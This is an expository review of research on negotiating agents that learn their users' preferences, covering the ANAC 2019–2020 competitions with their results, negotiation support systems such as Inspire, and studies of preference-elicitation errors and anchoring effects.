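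The case for learning the user's preferences accurately is strongest when the agent doesn't yet know what it will have to decide. Before bargaining starts, the agent may have no reliable model of the opponent, and a mistake in that model distorts its estimate of every question's value. If Alice's agent wrongly believes that the neighbour will accept the later deal with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8, it values the original question at 0.003 instead of 0.024 and probably won't ask. Magra's questions don't depend on the opponent, and the user can answer them at her convenience instead of during the talks.

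The answers may also be useful in later negotiations. A household that trades energy every day could use the same weights hundreds of times, so a question worth 0.003 in each negotiation could make up for the 0.1 lost by asking it in little more than a month. Baarslag and Kaisers calculate the value for one negotiation only. An agent could add the expected gains from later negotiations, but it would need some idea of what they will be about.

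Nobody has yet tested Magra's sequence against the value-of-information method in the same negotiations. The entropy agents that Baarslag and Kaisers' method outperformed lacked the main strength of Magra's questions, the ability to generalise from one bid to another. Magra and colleagues measured only how far their questions narrowed the possible weights, and they acknowledge that the effect on an agent's bargaining results still needs testing.

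## The ANAC competitions on preference uncertainty, 2019 and 2020

The organisers of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) set entrants a new problem each year. In 2019 and 2020, agents in the main league had only partial information about the preferences of the user they negotiated for.

### The 2019 task and results

In 2019, each agent received a ranking of *d* randomly drawn bids, ω₁ ≤ ω₂ ≤ … ≤ ω_d. The ranking came from a hidden linear additive function *u*, which also determined the agent's score for any agreement it reached.

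*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition 2019* (Baarslag, 2019) gave the remaining rules. A negotiation could last at most 1,000 rounds, with a time-out after about a minute. Each agent knew its own reservation value as a number and could not carry anything over from one negotiation to the next. The call also asked entrants to estimate "the best fitting linear utility function" and suggested regression and linear programming.

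Twenty-one agents took part, and each negotiated with every other agent five times in each scenario. The organisers ranked the agents by the average utility they obtained for their own users and by the average product of both sides' utilities.

| Agent | Own user's utility | Rank | Product of both utilities | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentGG | 0.757 | 1 | 0.540 | 5 |
| KakeSoba | 0.743 | 2 | 0.526 | 7 |
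| SAGA | 0.732 | 3 | 0.542 | 4 |
| winkyAgent | 0.709 | 7 | 0.563 | 1 |
| FSEGA2019 | 0.700 | 8 | 0.550 | 2 |
| AgentGP | 0.695 | 10 | 0.546 | 3 |
| IBasic | 0.320 | 21 | 0.136 | 21 |

On the first measure, the winner finished only 0.07 ahead of the agent in twelfth place. Aydoğan and colleagues give no margins of error, so AgentGG's lead of 0.014 over KakeSoba could be due to chance.

### Was the ranking enough?

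The organisers concluded from the top scores that an agent can reconstruct enough of the true utility function from a ranking of some of the bids. But Aydoğan and colleagues report no control in which the agents had the true functions, so there is no baseline for the score of 0.757. An agent that knew *u* might have scored 0.77 or 0.90 against the same opponents. Aydoğan and colleagues also don't report how close the agents' estimates came to the true functions, or how the scores changed with the length of the ranking, although the tournament varied it.

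Such a control would be simple to run, because the Genius platform already stores the hidden function. The organisers could enter each agent twice, once with the ranking and once with the function, and the difference in its scores would measure how much it loses by not knowing the user's exact preferences. The experiment on choosing holidays with CP-nets included this kind of comparison.

Without the control, a high score could come from a good user model, a good opponent model or well-timed concessions. winkyAgent ranked seventh on its own user's utility and first on the product of both sides' utilities. Dividing each agent's product by its own user's utility gives a rough estimate of its opponents' utility, which was 0.79 for winkyAgent's opponents and 0.71 for AgentGG's. The two agents may have understood their users equally well and differed only in how much they conceded. The lowest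 scores are just as hard to interpret, since a poor estimate of the user's preferences and a failure to reach agreements would both produce them.

In the larger test of ANESIA by Bagga and colleagues, FSEGA2019 had only a ranking but did better than at least two rivals that had their users' true utilities. This suggests that an agent can bargain well from a ranking. It also shows how much tactics can matter, so a good result is weak evidence of an accurate user model.

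The organisers' conclusion is still probably right, at least for the users they simulated. The linear program of Tsimpoukis and colleagues provides better evidence for it, and their simulated users also had exactly additive preferences and made no mistakes.

### Paid questions in 2020

To find out how much information an agent needs, the organisers planned to start the 2020 agents with very little and let them buy more. According to the call for entries (ANAC, 2020), the agent again received a partial ranking, this time always including the best and worst possible bids. At any point it could send a bid with a list of others and learn which of those the user liked more than the first and which less. A program with access to the full utility function played the user and always answered correctly.

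Each question carried a fixed penalty, however long the ranking was. Suppose the tenant's agent asks where the six-month contract at 900 from April belongs in her ranking of five. She places it fourth, below the 12-month contract at 1100 and above the 24-month contract at 1000. With one question, the agent learns how the new contract compares with all five others. The answer also rules out the rent-heavy function, which would have put the contract third.

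The organisers added up the penalties for an agent's questions, called the total "bother", and subtracted it from the utility of the outcome. The call gave a default penalty of 0.1 per question, but the tournament used 0.01 and 0.001. At these levels, a question would bother the tenant as much as paying about 67 or 7 more in rent over a year. Both penalties are more plausible for a simple comparison than those at which Pandora's rule had its clearest lead.

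The rules also replaced the reservation value with a reservation bid. An agent that failed to reach a deal received the utility of this bid, so it no longer had a numerical value for no deal. It could, however, find out whether an offer was better than no deal by asking the user to compare the offer with the reservation bid. Her answer is only ordinal, but it is enough to protect her from a contract worse than no deal.

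Thirteen agents from eight institutions entered. *AhBuNe Agent* (Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan, 2023) describes the four domains. Each negotiation lasted at most 100 rounds. The last column of the table shows the number of independent weights and scores an agent has to estimate once it knows the best and worst bids.

| Domain | Possible bids | Ranked at the start | Reservation utility | Numbers to estimate |
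| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight booking | 36 | 10 | about 0.6 | 6 |
| Japan trip | 192 | 50 | about 0.2 | 10 |
| Fitness | 1,280 | 50 | about 0.2 | 15 |
| Party | 3,072 | 75 | about 0.6 | 16 |

These rankings were less sparse than the organisers had planned. In the party domain, the agent saw only 2.4% of the bids, but those 75 ranked bids were a lot of evidence for estimating 16 numbers. In three of the four domains, the agent started with at least 50 ranked bids, which had been enough for the linear program in the energy experiment.

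The five finalists were:

| Agent | Utility | Cost of questions | Score | Negotiations with a deal | Utility per deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 | 52% | 0.86 |
| Hamming Agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 | 70% | 0.75 |
| Shine Agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 | 68% | 0.74 |
| AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 | 54% | 0.86 |
| ANGEL Party | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 | 42% | 0.82 |

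AgentKT had the highest utility before penalties for asking questions were subtracted, but its penalties dropped it to fourth place. The top four agents were so close on utility that these penalties decided their order.

Yildirim and colleagues suggest that Hamming Agent and ANGEL Party may have lost to their AhBuNe Agent because they asked their users no questions and so knew less about them. The figures fit equally well with the explanation that AhBuNe Agent did better by holding out for better deals. It often failed to reach agreement, while Hamming Agent agreed more often but on worse deals. Holding out was fairly safe, because the reservation bids were worth about 0.4 on average, and AhBuNe Agent got nearly a third of its utility from failed negotiations. Its lead over Hamming Agent was especially large in flight booking. That domain had the fewest ranked bids, which would make questions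 more useful, but also one of the highest reservation utilities, which reduces the loss when a negotiation fails.

### The winning agent

AhBuNe Agent takes the best bid in the user's ranking, changes the values of some issues, and offers the result. It doesn't try to estimate exact utilities, but it does estimate how important each issue is to the user, and uses this to choose which issues to change.

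The agent first averages the ranking positions of the bids that contain each value, as the counting method does. It then takes the standard deviation of the averages for an issue's values as that issue's importance. In an example with 20 ranked parties, the averages for a DJ, a band and recorded music are 10.2, 8.7 and 9.75. Their standard deviation is 0.76, so music gets little weight. The standard deviation for location is 5.57, the highest of the six issues.

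For the tenant's five ranked contracts, the method gives 1.44 for rent, 0.59 for lease length and 0 for the date. These figures would be badly wrong as weights, since the date has a fifth of the weight in her true function, but they put the issues in the right order. An agent that uses only the order can therefore use a cruder estimate. The method is biased towards issues with few values. If the averages for two issues are evenly spaced over the same range, the standard deviation is 0.71 of the range for an issue with two values and 0.43 for an issue with four.

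The published formulas divide the agent's permitted changes about equally between the more important half of the issues and the less important half, with any odd change going to the less important half. With five changes, for example, the agent may make two to the more important issues and three to the less important ones. A change to a value that appears in the user's top-ranked bids uses one permitted change, and a change to any other value uses one from each half. The agent avoids values found only near the bottom of the ranking, and where possible picks values from the opponent's first offer, which it assumes is the opponent's favourite bid.

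The printed formula for the number of changes to the user's favourite bid is probably reversed. It multiplies the agent's target utility by the number of issues and rounds down. With six issues, the agent would make five changes at a target of 0.9 and four at 0.7, so it would move further from the favourite bid when it was meant to concede less.

The agent's target starts at about 0.84, rises to 0.9, dips, rises again and finally falls to about 0.7. Yildirim and colleagues hoped opponents would misread the rises as concessions.

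The agent accepts a total penalty of at most 0.05 for asking questions, which allows five at the higher penalty per question or fifty at the lower one. It can ask before bargaining starts, but only to bring the ranking up to ten bids, or to a tenth of all bids in a domain with no more than 100. The rankings in every tournament domain were already long enough, so by these rules the agent asked nothing at the start. All its questions came in the last 2% of the time, when it asks about bids the opponent has already offered, starting with those that differ most from the opponent's first offer. It then proposes the one its user likes best, if that bid is acceptable.

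This timing is sensible because an opponent that once offered a bid will probably still accept it, so the user's answer is likely to affect the outcome. The agent thus follows the main idea behind the value of information without calculating it.

### The baseline strategies

AgentKT's designers published its methods as a standard for later entrants to beat. Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021), in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, explain that it asks one question for each issue and then three more. For the first set, it takes the user's best bid and replaces the value of a single issue with the one in her worst bid. The tenant's agent would ask her to place these three contracts in her ranking:

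- 1100, 12 months, 1 March (worth 0.55 to her)
- 900, 6 months, 1 March (0.65)
- 900, 12 months, 1 April (0.80)

The lower she places a contract, the more weight the changed issue has. If her preferences are additive and she makes no mistakes, the answers give the exact order of the weights. AgentKT then assigns the weights in fixed, equal steps, from 1/(2K) for the least important of *K* issues to 3/(2K) for the most important. The tenant's weights would be 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, close to the true 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. But a tenant who cared about almost nothing except the rent would get the same weights.

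With the weights fixed, the agent finds the scores that violate the ranking least, much as the linear program does. It asks its three extra questions about bids it is about to offer. Ninagawa and colleagues say they chose the number three arbitrarily because they had no time to test others. In preliminary experiments after the competition, a regression that estimated weights and scores together was more accurate, although they give no figures. The hand-made formula for the weights was therefore an unnecessary restriction.

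Ninagawa and colleagues considered choosing questions by their value of information, but the calculation requires a model of the opponent's strategy, which an agent can hardly learn in one short negotiation. AgentKT instead asked a fixed number of questions, regardless of how much information the initial ranking contained. Since two of the five finalists had asked no questions, they concluded that questions weren't essential in this competition and that the initial rankings probably held enough information. They did not expect this to be true in general, and recommended that an agent recognise when it has enough information and stop asking.

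The tournament ran every scenario with a penalty of 0.001 per question and again with a penalty of 0.01, so an agent that asked the same questions each time incurred ten-elevenths of its total penalty at the higher rate. On that assumption, AgentKT would have scored about 0.658 at the lower penalty alone, slightly more than the winner's overall average, and about 0.609 at the higher penalty alone, about level with fifth place. Its questions may have been useful but not worth a penalty of 0.01 each.

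The finalists' results suggest that simple methods were enough for users like these. The winning agent only ranked the issues, and the runner-up never consulted its user. The results are weaker evidence about whether asking the user questions helps, because they don't compare the same agent with and without questions. A harder test would give agents five ranked bids at the start instead of fifty.

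### The league since 2020

The main league then turned to other problems. Ninagawa and colleagues expected the 2021 league to include repeated negotiations, and ANAC lists the 2022 task as learning during the tournament from every previous encounter. An agent learns about its opponents from those encounters. *ChargingBoul* (2025), an account of one of the 2022 entrants, describes agents that bargained with predefined preference profiles and linear additive utilities.

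In 2024 agents had even more information. According to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025), in *[COMP24] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*, each had its own utility function and its opponent's, and had to estimate only the opponent's reservation value.

The 2025 league brought back uncertainty about what a deal is worth, though for a different reason. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, describe an agent that negotiates with several opponents in turn and receives a utility for the combination of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter collects offers and keeps only the best. The agent knows the utility function exactly, but it can't tell how much an offer adds until it has finished the later negotiations. Some entrants assumed there would be no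 further deals, while others estimated how likely each future deal was. The joint winners were RUFL, which used a tree search of limited depth, and SAC Agent, which used reinforcement learning.

For 2026 the league asked agents to mislead their opponents. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gives each agent its own utility function and reservation value, and asks it to estimate the opponent's utility function. The agent scores for the deal, and the two sides divide an extra point according to the accuracy of their estimates. Let τ_A be agent A's accuracy, based on Kendall's rank correlation and scaled from 0 to 1. Without ties, it is the share of pairs of bids that A puts in the order its opponent really prefers. Agent A then receives

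τ_A / (τ_A + τ_B)

of the point. If A orders 80% of the pairs correctly and B only 50%, A gets 0.62 and B gets 0.38. An agent therefore gains by modelling its opponent well and by making its own preferences hard to read, so a feint like AhBuNe Agent's fluctuating target could now earn points even when it doesn't improve the deal.

This scoring rule measures the accuracy of a model separately from the quality of the bargain. The 2019 and 2020 leagues did not do this for the agent's model of its own user. If the organisers had scored the estimated utility functions against the hidden ones, they could have tested their conclusion about rankings directly.

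The main-league tasks of 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026 did not include uncertainty about the agent's own user. It may return in another form in 2027 with the new Hybrid Intelligence league, which ANAC (2026) announced in October 2026. In this league, an agent and a human partner negotiate as one team against a third party and share a score. The organisers have not yet published the rules, so it is not known whether the agent will have to find out what its partner wants.

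## Support systems that model a person's interests before and during bargaining

The simulated users in these competitions answered every question correctly, but real people make mistakes when they state their preferences. Negotiation support systems offer a way to measure those mistakes. This software models a person's interests and advises her, while she makes the offers and decides what to accept. It needs the same kind of utility function as an autonomous agent, but the user can see the numbers and override them.

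### A session with Inspire

Inspire went online in July 1996 as a tool for research and training. Kersten and Noronha present it as the first system designed for negotiating on the web in *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* (1997). In *Negotiation Via the World Wide Web* (1997), they count 281 two-party negotiations by April 1997, involving managers, engineers and students from over 50 countries.

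A session starts with preparation, in which each user builds a utility function that scores offers from 0 to 100. If the tenant used Inspire, she would first divide 100 points among the issues, giving 45 to the rent, 35 to the lease and 20 to the date. She would then score the values within each issue, giving the best value all the issue's points and the worst none. A rent of 1000 would get 27 of the 45 points, and a 24-month lease would get 14 of the 35.

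In the third step, Inspire shows her a few complete contracts and asks her to rate each one as a whole. It picks them using an orthogonal design, which combines the values of different issues evenly so that their effects can be separated. A linear regression then finds the scores that best fit her ratings. This method is called hybrid conjoint analysis because it combines scores for the separate parts of a contract with ratings of whole contracts.

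A small design that uses only the best and worst values needs four contracts:

| Contract | Rating implied by her scores | Rating after she looks at the whole contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900, 12 months, 1 March | 100 | 100 |
| 900, 6 months, 1 April | 45 | 25 |
| 1100, 12 months, 1 April | 35 | 35 |
| 1100, 6 months, 1 March | 20 | 20 |

In the middle column, the two contracts at 900 average 72.5 and the two at 1100 average 27.5, so the rent is worth 45 points, the difference between them. Suppose the tenant decides that a six-month lease from April is worth only 25, even at a low rent. The same calculation then gives 35 points for the rent, 45 for the lease and 30 for the date (before rescaling). Changing one rating has shifted all three weights and made the lease the most important issue. With so few contracts, the regression can't show whether the change was a considered correction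 or a slip.

During the bargaining, Inspire displays the score of every offer the user composes or receives. She can send messages with an offer or separately. A graph shows both sides' offers over time, scored on her own scale because the other side's scores are private. She can also revise her scores. Kersten and Noronha noticed that some users did this often, apparently to get a graph with a high final score.

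Once the two sides agree on a contract, Inspire uses both scoring systems together for the first time to check whether another contract would be better for one side without being worse for the other. If there is one and both users want to continue, Inspire shows each of them five improved contracts. It locks the scores at this stage because a change by one user could make the existing deal look efficient and end the mediation unexpectedly.

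Kersten and Noronha describe two users, with the login names misty and ldias, who negotiated the price, delivery, payment and returns for bicycle parts. The fourth offer from ldias was worse than his third for both of them. By his own scores it was a concession, but misty saw only that it was worse for her. She thought he was hardening his position and quickly accepted. Inspire then suggested better contracts, and after one more offer each they reached an efficient deal. Kersten and Noronha report that such misunderstandings were very common, so a user can misread her opponent's intentions even when her own scores are accurate.

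### Scores from messages and from interests

Negoisst, a support system by Schoop and colleagues, also uses a hybrid conjoint method but emphasizes communication more. According to the University of Hohenheim, senders label each message with its purpose, such as a formal offer or an informal question. From the label, the landlord would know whether "could you manage 1000?" commits the tenant to anything. Annotations link the text of a message to the issues under negotiation, and the system estimates the utility of the offers.

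The Pocket Negotiator, by Hindriks, Jonker and colleagues, starts with the interests behind the issues. The tenant might find it easier to say that she wants to save money, have a secure home and start a new job on time than to assign points to a lease. A system of this kind could give these interests weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If saving money depended nine-tenths on the rent and one-tenth on the lease, security only on the lease, and the job only on the date, the issue weights would be

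- rent: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- lease: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.35
- date: 0.20

These are the tenant's true weights, and she never had to rate the issues themselves. But someone has to decide how the interests relate to the issues, and a mistake there would distort the weights as much as a mistake by the tenant would.

Later systems helped users more actively. *Aspire* (Kersten and Lo, 2003) combined a support system with software agents that offer advice suited to the situation and carry out some tasks themselves. Feedback from several thousand users of the earlier web system had indicated that such help would make that system more effective.

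### How accurately people fill in the scores

A person's account of her own preferences is hard to check because researchers have nothing to compare it with. They can solve this by asking people to represent somebody else whose preferences are known. In two Inspire experiments, in 2015 and 2016, students from eight countries negotiated a contract between a musician and a broadcasting company. The contract covered four issues (the number of concerts, the number of songs, the royalties and the signing bonus), with 240 possible combinations. The students had five days, and both their result and their effort counted towards a course grade.

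The main analysis covers the students who represented the musician, 174 in the first experiment and 161 in the second. They all read the same description of his preferences and saw the importance of each issue and value shown as a circle in the first experiment and as a bar in the second. They then assigned points to the issues and values without rating whole contracts.

Each student's scores rank the four issues and the values within each issue, giving five rankings. The researchers measured ordinal accuracy as the share of these rankings that matched the musician's.

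| Result | Circles | Bars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five rankings correct | 22% | 22% |
| At most one ranking wrong | 50% | 55% |
| Ranking of the issues correct | 34.5% | 28% |
| Average share of rankings correct | 0.64 | 0.65 |

About 7% of the students got every ranking wrong. Between 70 and 80% correctly ranked the options for concerts, royalties and bonus, which were easier because the musician's preferences rose or fell steadily down the list. Fewer students correctly ranked the options for the number of songs, because the musician preferred 14 songs to both 11 and 15.

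The students were probably less careless than the low share of perfect scores suggests. The musician considered two of the issues equally important, so a student who gave them 33 and 32 points got that ranking wrong. The scoring screen also listed the last two issues in a different order from the description, and some students may not have noticed. A hurried user could easily make the same mistake with her own preferences. Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2018) found that Inspire negotiators relied on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, when they prepared their scores.

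Ordinal accuracy can miss serious errors. It is 1 for the rent-heavy function, which misled the tenant's agent earlier although it puts her issues, rents, leases and dates in the correct order. The researchers therefore used a second measure, which counts misplaced points:

CI = Σⱼ |wⱼ − w′ⱼ| + Σⱼ wⱼ Σₖ |vⱼₖ − v′ⱼₖ|.

Here wⱼ is the true weight of issue *j* in points, and w′ⱼ is the weight the representative gave it. The v's are the scores of the values within an issue, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the rent-heavy function, the weights are 60, 30 and 10 instead of 45, 35 and 20, which adds 30 points. A rent of 1000 gets a third of the rent's points instead of 60%, which adds 12, and the 24-month lease adds about 2, for a total of about 44. In the experiments, students with more correct rankings also tended to misplace fewer points.

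The circles caused a further problem because a circle with twice the radius has four times the area. If three circles have radii in the ratio 3:2:1, the weights are 50, 33 and 17 by radius but 64, 29 and 7 by area. The students' scores were closer to the radii than to the areas. Among students who got all five rankings right, those with bars misplaced fewer points than those with circles, whether the researchers measured the circles by radius or area. Over all students, bars were significantly better only when the circles were measured by area.

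### What the errors did to the bargaining

The researchers also compared each negotiation move as measured by the student's scores and by the musician's. In the circle experiment, with the areas as the reference, students with at most one wrong ranking correctly classified 93% of moves as concessions, reversals or neither, compared with 83% for students with two or three wrong rankings. In the bar experiment the figures were 86% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the bar-experiment students with two or three wrong rankings misjudged the value of an offer by 13% on average, or about 9 points for a typical offer of 68.

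The errors had less effect on the final deals. Of the students representing the musician, 143 reached agreement in the first experiment and 126 in the second. By the musician's scores, the most accurate group got better deals than the least accurate group, but most differences between neighbouring groups were not significant.

One likely reason is that the students converged on a few compromises. Five of the 240 contracts made up half of the agreements in the first experiment and 60% in the second. A student who had scored the options poorly could settle on one of these popular contracts and do as well as a more careful student. An autonomous agent that searches hundreds of bids for the highest score would be less protected from poor scoring.

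### When a displayed score helps

The benefit of a support system depends on the quality of the information behind its scores. In 2010, Kersten and colleagues reported an earlier Inspire experiment in which some participants received numbers, as well as words and pictures, describing the preferences they had to represent. Those who had the numbers and used the analytical tools did significantly better than people without the tools. When participants had only words and pictures, the tools made no difference.

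In the group with only words and pictures, the participants' scores for their agreements were right on average, but the errors had a standard deviation of 15.45 points. Suppose the tenant's system gives a contract 60 points, and no deal is worth 50 to her. If the contract's true value to her is normally distributed around the displayed score with the same standard deviation, the contract has about a one in four chance of being worse than no deal. Displaying "probably between 45 and 75" instead of "60" would alert her to this risk.

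A clear display can also replace conversation. Weber and colleagues found in 2006 that Inspire users with the history graph wrote 334 fewer words than users without it. Writing less saves effort when the scores are right, but it gives the user fewer chances to notice when they are wrong. She may also check the contract less carefully, as people did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues after an assistant had asked about their preferences.

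Inspire's search for better deals has the same weakness. If the tenant had entered the rent-heavy scores, the system would not suggest switching from the six-month contract at 900 to the 12-month contract at 1100, even if both sides would gain.

The researchers who ran the musician experiments suggested that software show the user's finished scores as a bar chart. The tenant might then notice that her bar for the rent was twice as tall as the one for the lease. They also suggested adding comparisons between pairs of options to catch errors in the rankings.

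Kersten and Noronha wrote in 1997 that people rarely used support systems in real negotiations. More than twenty years later, Vente and colleagues still listed the difficulty of eliciting preferences and a lack of user trust among the main barriers to adoption. They recommended software that explains its beliefs and states the risk of different outcomes. They also noted that trust can conflict with performance, because a user wants to be able to predict what her agent will do, but an opponent who can predict it can exploit it. The agent would therefore have to show its explanations only to the user.

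### Scoring each issue or ranking whole contracts

People make many mistakes when they assign points, so ranking complete contracts might seem safer. In *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support Based on Scoring Systems*, Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2018) compared direct rating with a mixture of two whole-contract methods, MARS ("measuring attractiveness near reference solutions") and UTASTAR, a variant of the UTA method, which recovers scores from a ranking.

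*Can holistic declaration of preferences improve a negotiation offer scoring system?* (2022) showed in a simulation that UTA-based methods could produce accurate scores. With real negotiators, however, the methods were less accurate than direct rating unless the researchers chose the example offers in advance.

The tenant's preferences suggest why the choice of examples could matter so much. Her three favourite contracts all have a 12-month lease:

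- 900, 12 months, 1 March (100 points)
- 1000, 12 months, 1 March (82)
- 900, 12 months, 1 April (80)

If she ranked these three, the software would learn that she would rather pay 1000 than move in a month late, but nothing about how much the length of the lease matters to her. People who pick their own examples may well choose similar ones like these, while a designer can include less attractive contracts so that every issue varies.

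In a further experiment, Wachowicz and Roszkowska used a fixed set of offers, added elements of direct rating and let people improve the result over several rounds. This produced better scores, but users had mixed opinions of the method. Inspire's original procedure had also combined direct ratings with judgements of whole contracts, in that order. The results support such a combination more than a complete switch to rankings, at least if the designer chooses the contracts. They also show that people don't necessarily prefer the most accurate procedure, which matters if they are free to abandon it.

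### What a series of offers reveals

A person also reveals information about her preferences when she bargains. Vetschera proposed a volume-based measure of this information in *Learning about preferences in electronic negotiations* (2009). Before the first offer, many sets of preference weights are possible, and they fill a geometric region. Each offer can rule out part of the region, and the smaller the remaining volume, the more an observer could have learned.

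For the tenant's three issues, the possible weights form a triangle, so the volume is an area. Suppose the landlord knows the best and worst value of each issue for her, and she makes these offers in turn:

1. 900, 12 months, 1 April
2. 900, 6 months, 1 March
3. 1100, 12 months, 1 March

If each offer is a concession, she values the first at least as much as the second. The two offers have the same rent, so the lease must weigh at least as much as the date, which rules out half of the triangle. The step from the second offer to the third implies that the rent weighs at least as much as the lease. This leaves one-sixth of the triangle, where the weights from heaviest to lightest are rent, lease, date.

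A support system could use the same calculation to check its own user's scores. If the tenant kept making offers that were concessions only if the lease mattered more to her than the rent, the system could prompt her to check the points she had entered. This would work less well for a user who composed every offer by watching the displayed score, because her offers would agree with the scores even if the scores were wrong.

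The calculation also depends on the offers being real concessions. Not all of AhBuNe Agent's offers are, so an observer who assumed they were would rule out the wrong weights. Even when every offer is a real concession, many weights may remain possible. The tenant's true weights and the rent-heavy ones both lie in the remaining sixth of the triangle, so the landlord could not tell from these three offers whether she would accept 1100 for a 12-month lease from March.

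## Preferences that form and change during the negotiation

Vetschera's calculation, like the linear program and the Gaussian process, assumes that the user keeps one utility function throughout. Gimpel, in *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, gives some reasons to doubt this. Vetschera analysed thousands of Inspire negotiations and found that in about a quarter of them, users' behaviour did not fit the scores they had entered beforehand. In a data set that Cray and Kersten described, 60.2% of agreements were inefficient by those scores, but only 20.8% of the negotiators were willing to accept one of Inspire's improved contracts.

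If users' preferences had changed during the talks, the suggested contracts might no longer have been improvements. But Gimpel points out that the scores may have been wrong from the start, that another round of bargaining takes effort, and that people may not want to admit they could have done better. Since only 22% of the students who represented the musician got all his rankings right, wrong scores probably explain much of the pattern.

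A user's preferences can change because she learns a fact or discovers that she cares about something she had never considered. A question or an offer can also create a preference where she had none, and she may value a contract differently once she knows who proposed it. How an agent should respond depends on which of these has happened.

### New facts and new issues

Suppose the tenant's employer extends her job from one year to two. She now prefers a 24-month lease, although she still wants the same things from a home. An agent that models her interests as well as the issues, as the Pocket Negotiator does, can keep the weights of the interests and revise only the link between security and lease length. A ranking of contracts alone wouldn't show which comparisons depended on the old job.

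New facts can also change the reservation value. *Beyond the First Offer* cites Raiffa's view that negotiators keep adjusting their estimates of reservation prices as they bargain. If another landlord withdraws a flat the tenant was counting on, she should accept worse contracts than before, even though her weights and scores have not changed.

A new issue changes the set of possible bids. Suppose the landlord mentions a clause that would let the tenant leave at three months' notice, and she realises it deserves a fifth of the total weight. The agent multiplies every old utility by 0.8 and adds 0.2 for contracts that include the clause. Her old ranking still holds among contracts without the clause. But if the other flats she could rent all include the clause, the value of no deal rises from 0.5 to 0.6 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2). The contract at 1000 for 12 months from April, without the clause, falls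 from 0.62 to about 0.50, so the agent should now refuse it.

No question about rent, lease length or move-in date would have revealed this preference. The support system Negoisst allows for such discoveries because its users can extend the agenda during the talks, according to the University of Hohenheim.

### Preferences that a question creates

Slovic and other decision researchers argue that people often have no ready-made value for something and construct one when asked. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this on 55 MBA students. They showed the students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might commit them to buying a product.

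Students with the highest fifth of numbers would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those with the lowest fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines more than the other.

In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second tone. Researchers then asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When participants later named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of various lengths, the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40, and people who had heard no price for 44. All of them had heard the tone before pricing it, so the difference wasn't due to unfamiliarity with it.

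These results seem to support asking for rankings instead of numbers, but rankings don't fully protect against the influence of arbitrary figures, because rent is itself money. When the tenant says whether she prefers 12 months at 1000 to 24 months at 900, she is judging whether the shorter lease is worth an extra 100 a month. An arbitrary figure could shift that judgement without changing how she ranks the rents or the leases separately.

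The way a question is asked can also reverse a person's ranking of the options. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment by Hsee and others in which people judged two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, while the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, and people who compared them favoured the second. An agent might likewise infer one ranking of contracts if it asks the tenant to rate each separately and another if it asks her to compare them.

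Attempts to replicate the effect of arbitrary numbers have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects on how much people valued ordinary goods and none on how much they valued lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, list a Swedish replication that found significant effects for five of six products, a failed replication of the experiment with the tone, and weak or null effects in field experiments. Their own studies produced strong effects, near the middle of the range of earlier results. Differences in procedure did not explain the disagreement between studies, but the effect depended on how well the arbitrary numbers matched the prices people might plausibly pay.

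*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results covering all kinds of numerical judgement, found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random or people had a financial incentive. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, varied such conditions. Incentives made little or no difference, but the effect shrank when the anchor was less informative about the answer.

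The evidence is therefore weakest for irrelevant numbers such as social security digits, but an agent's numbers are usually relevant. If the agent asks the tenant whether she would pay 1050 for a March start, she may reasonably assume that 1050 is a realistic price, so the question could influence her more than a random number would.

### Growing attached to an offer

Gimpel argues that offers can have a similar effect. If a landlord's offer includes a lift, the tenant may begin to feel entitled to one before she has signed anything. She then sees a later offer without a lift as a loss, and may reject it even if it is better overall by her original preferences. The book *Preferences in Negotiations* attributes this attachment to expectations that people form as they exchange offers.

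To test this, Gimpel had 42 students bargain online with a software landlord over the rent, a lift and a balcony. The landlord always offered a lift to one group and never to another, and did the same with the balcony for two other groups. The remaining terms varied at random. A second landlord then offered everyone the same contract, and the students stated how much lower the monthly rent would have to be for them to give up the lift or the balcony.

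| The landlord's offers | Students | Rent cut for losing the lift | Rent cut for losing the balcony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always included a lift | 13 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Never included a lift | 14 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Always included a balcony | 7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Never included a balcony | 8 | 15.2 | 3.9 |

Students wanted more compensation for losing something the landlord had always offered than for losing something he had never offered. Both differences were significant at the 5% level in one-sided tests. But not all the results fit the theory. Students in the balcony groups, who were offered a lift only some of the time, wanted more for giving it up than students who had always been offered one. The groups were also very small, and the only reward was a lottery for 50 euros that didn't depend on the students' choices. The experiment suggests that offers can change preferences but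 gives no reliable estimate of how much.

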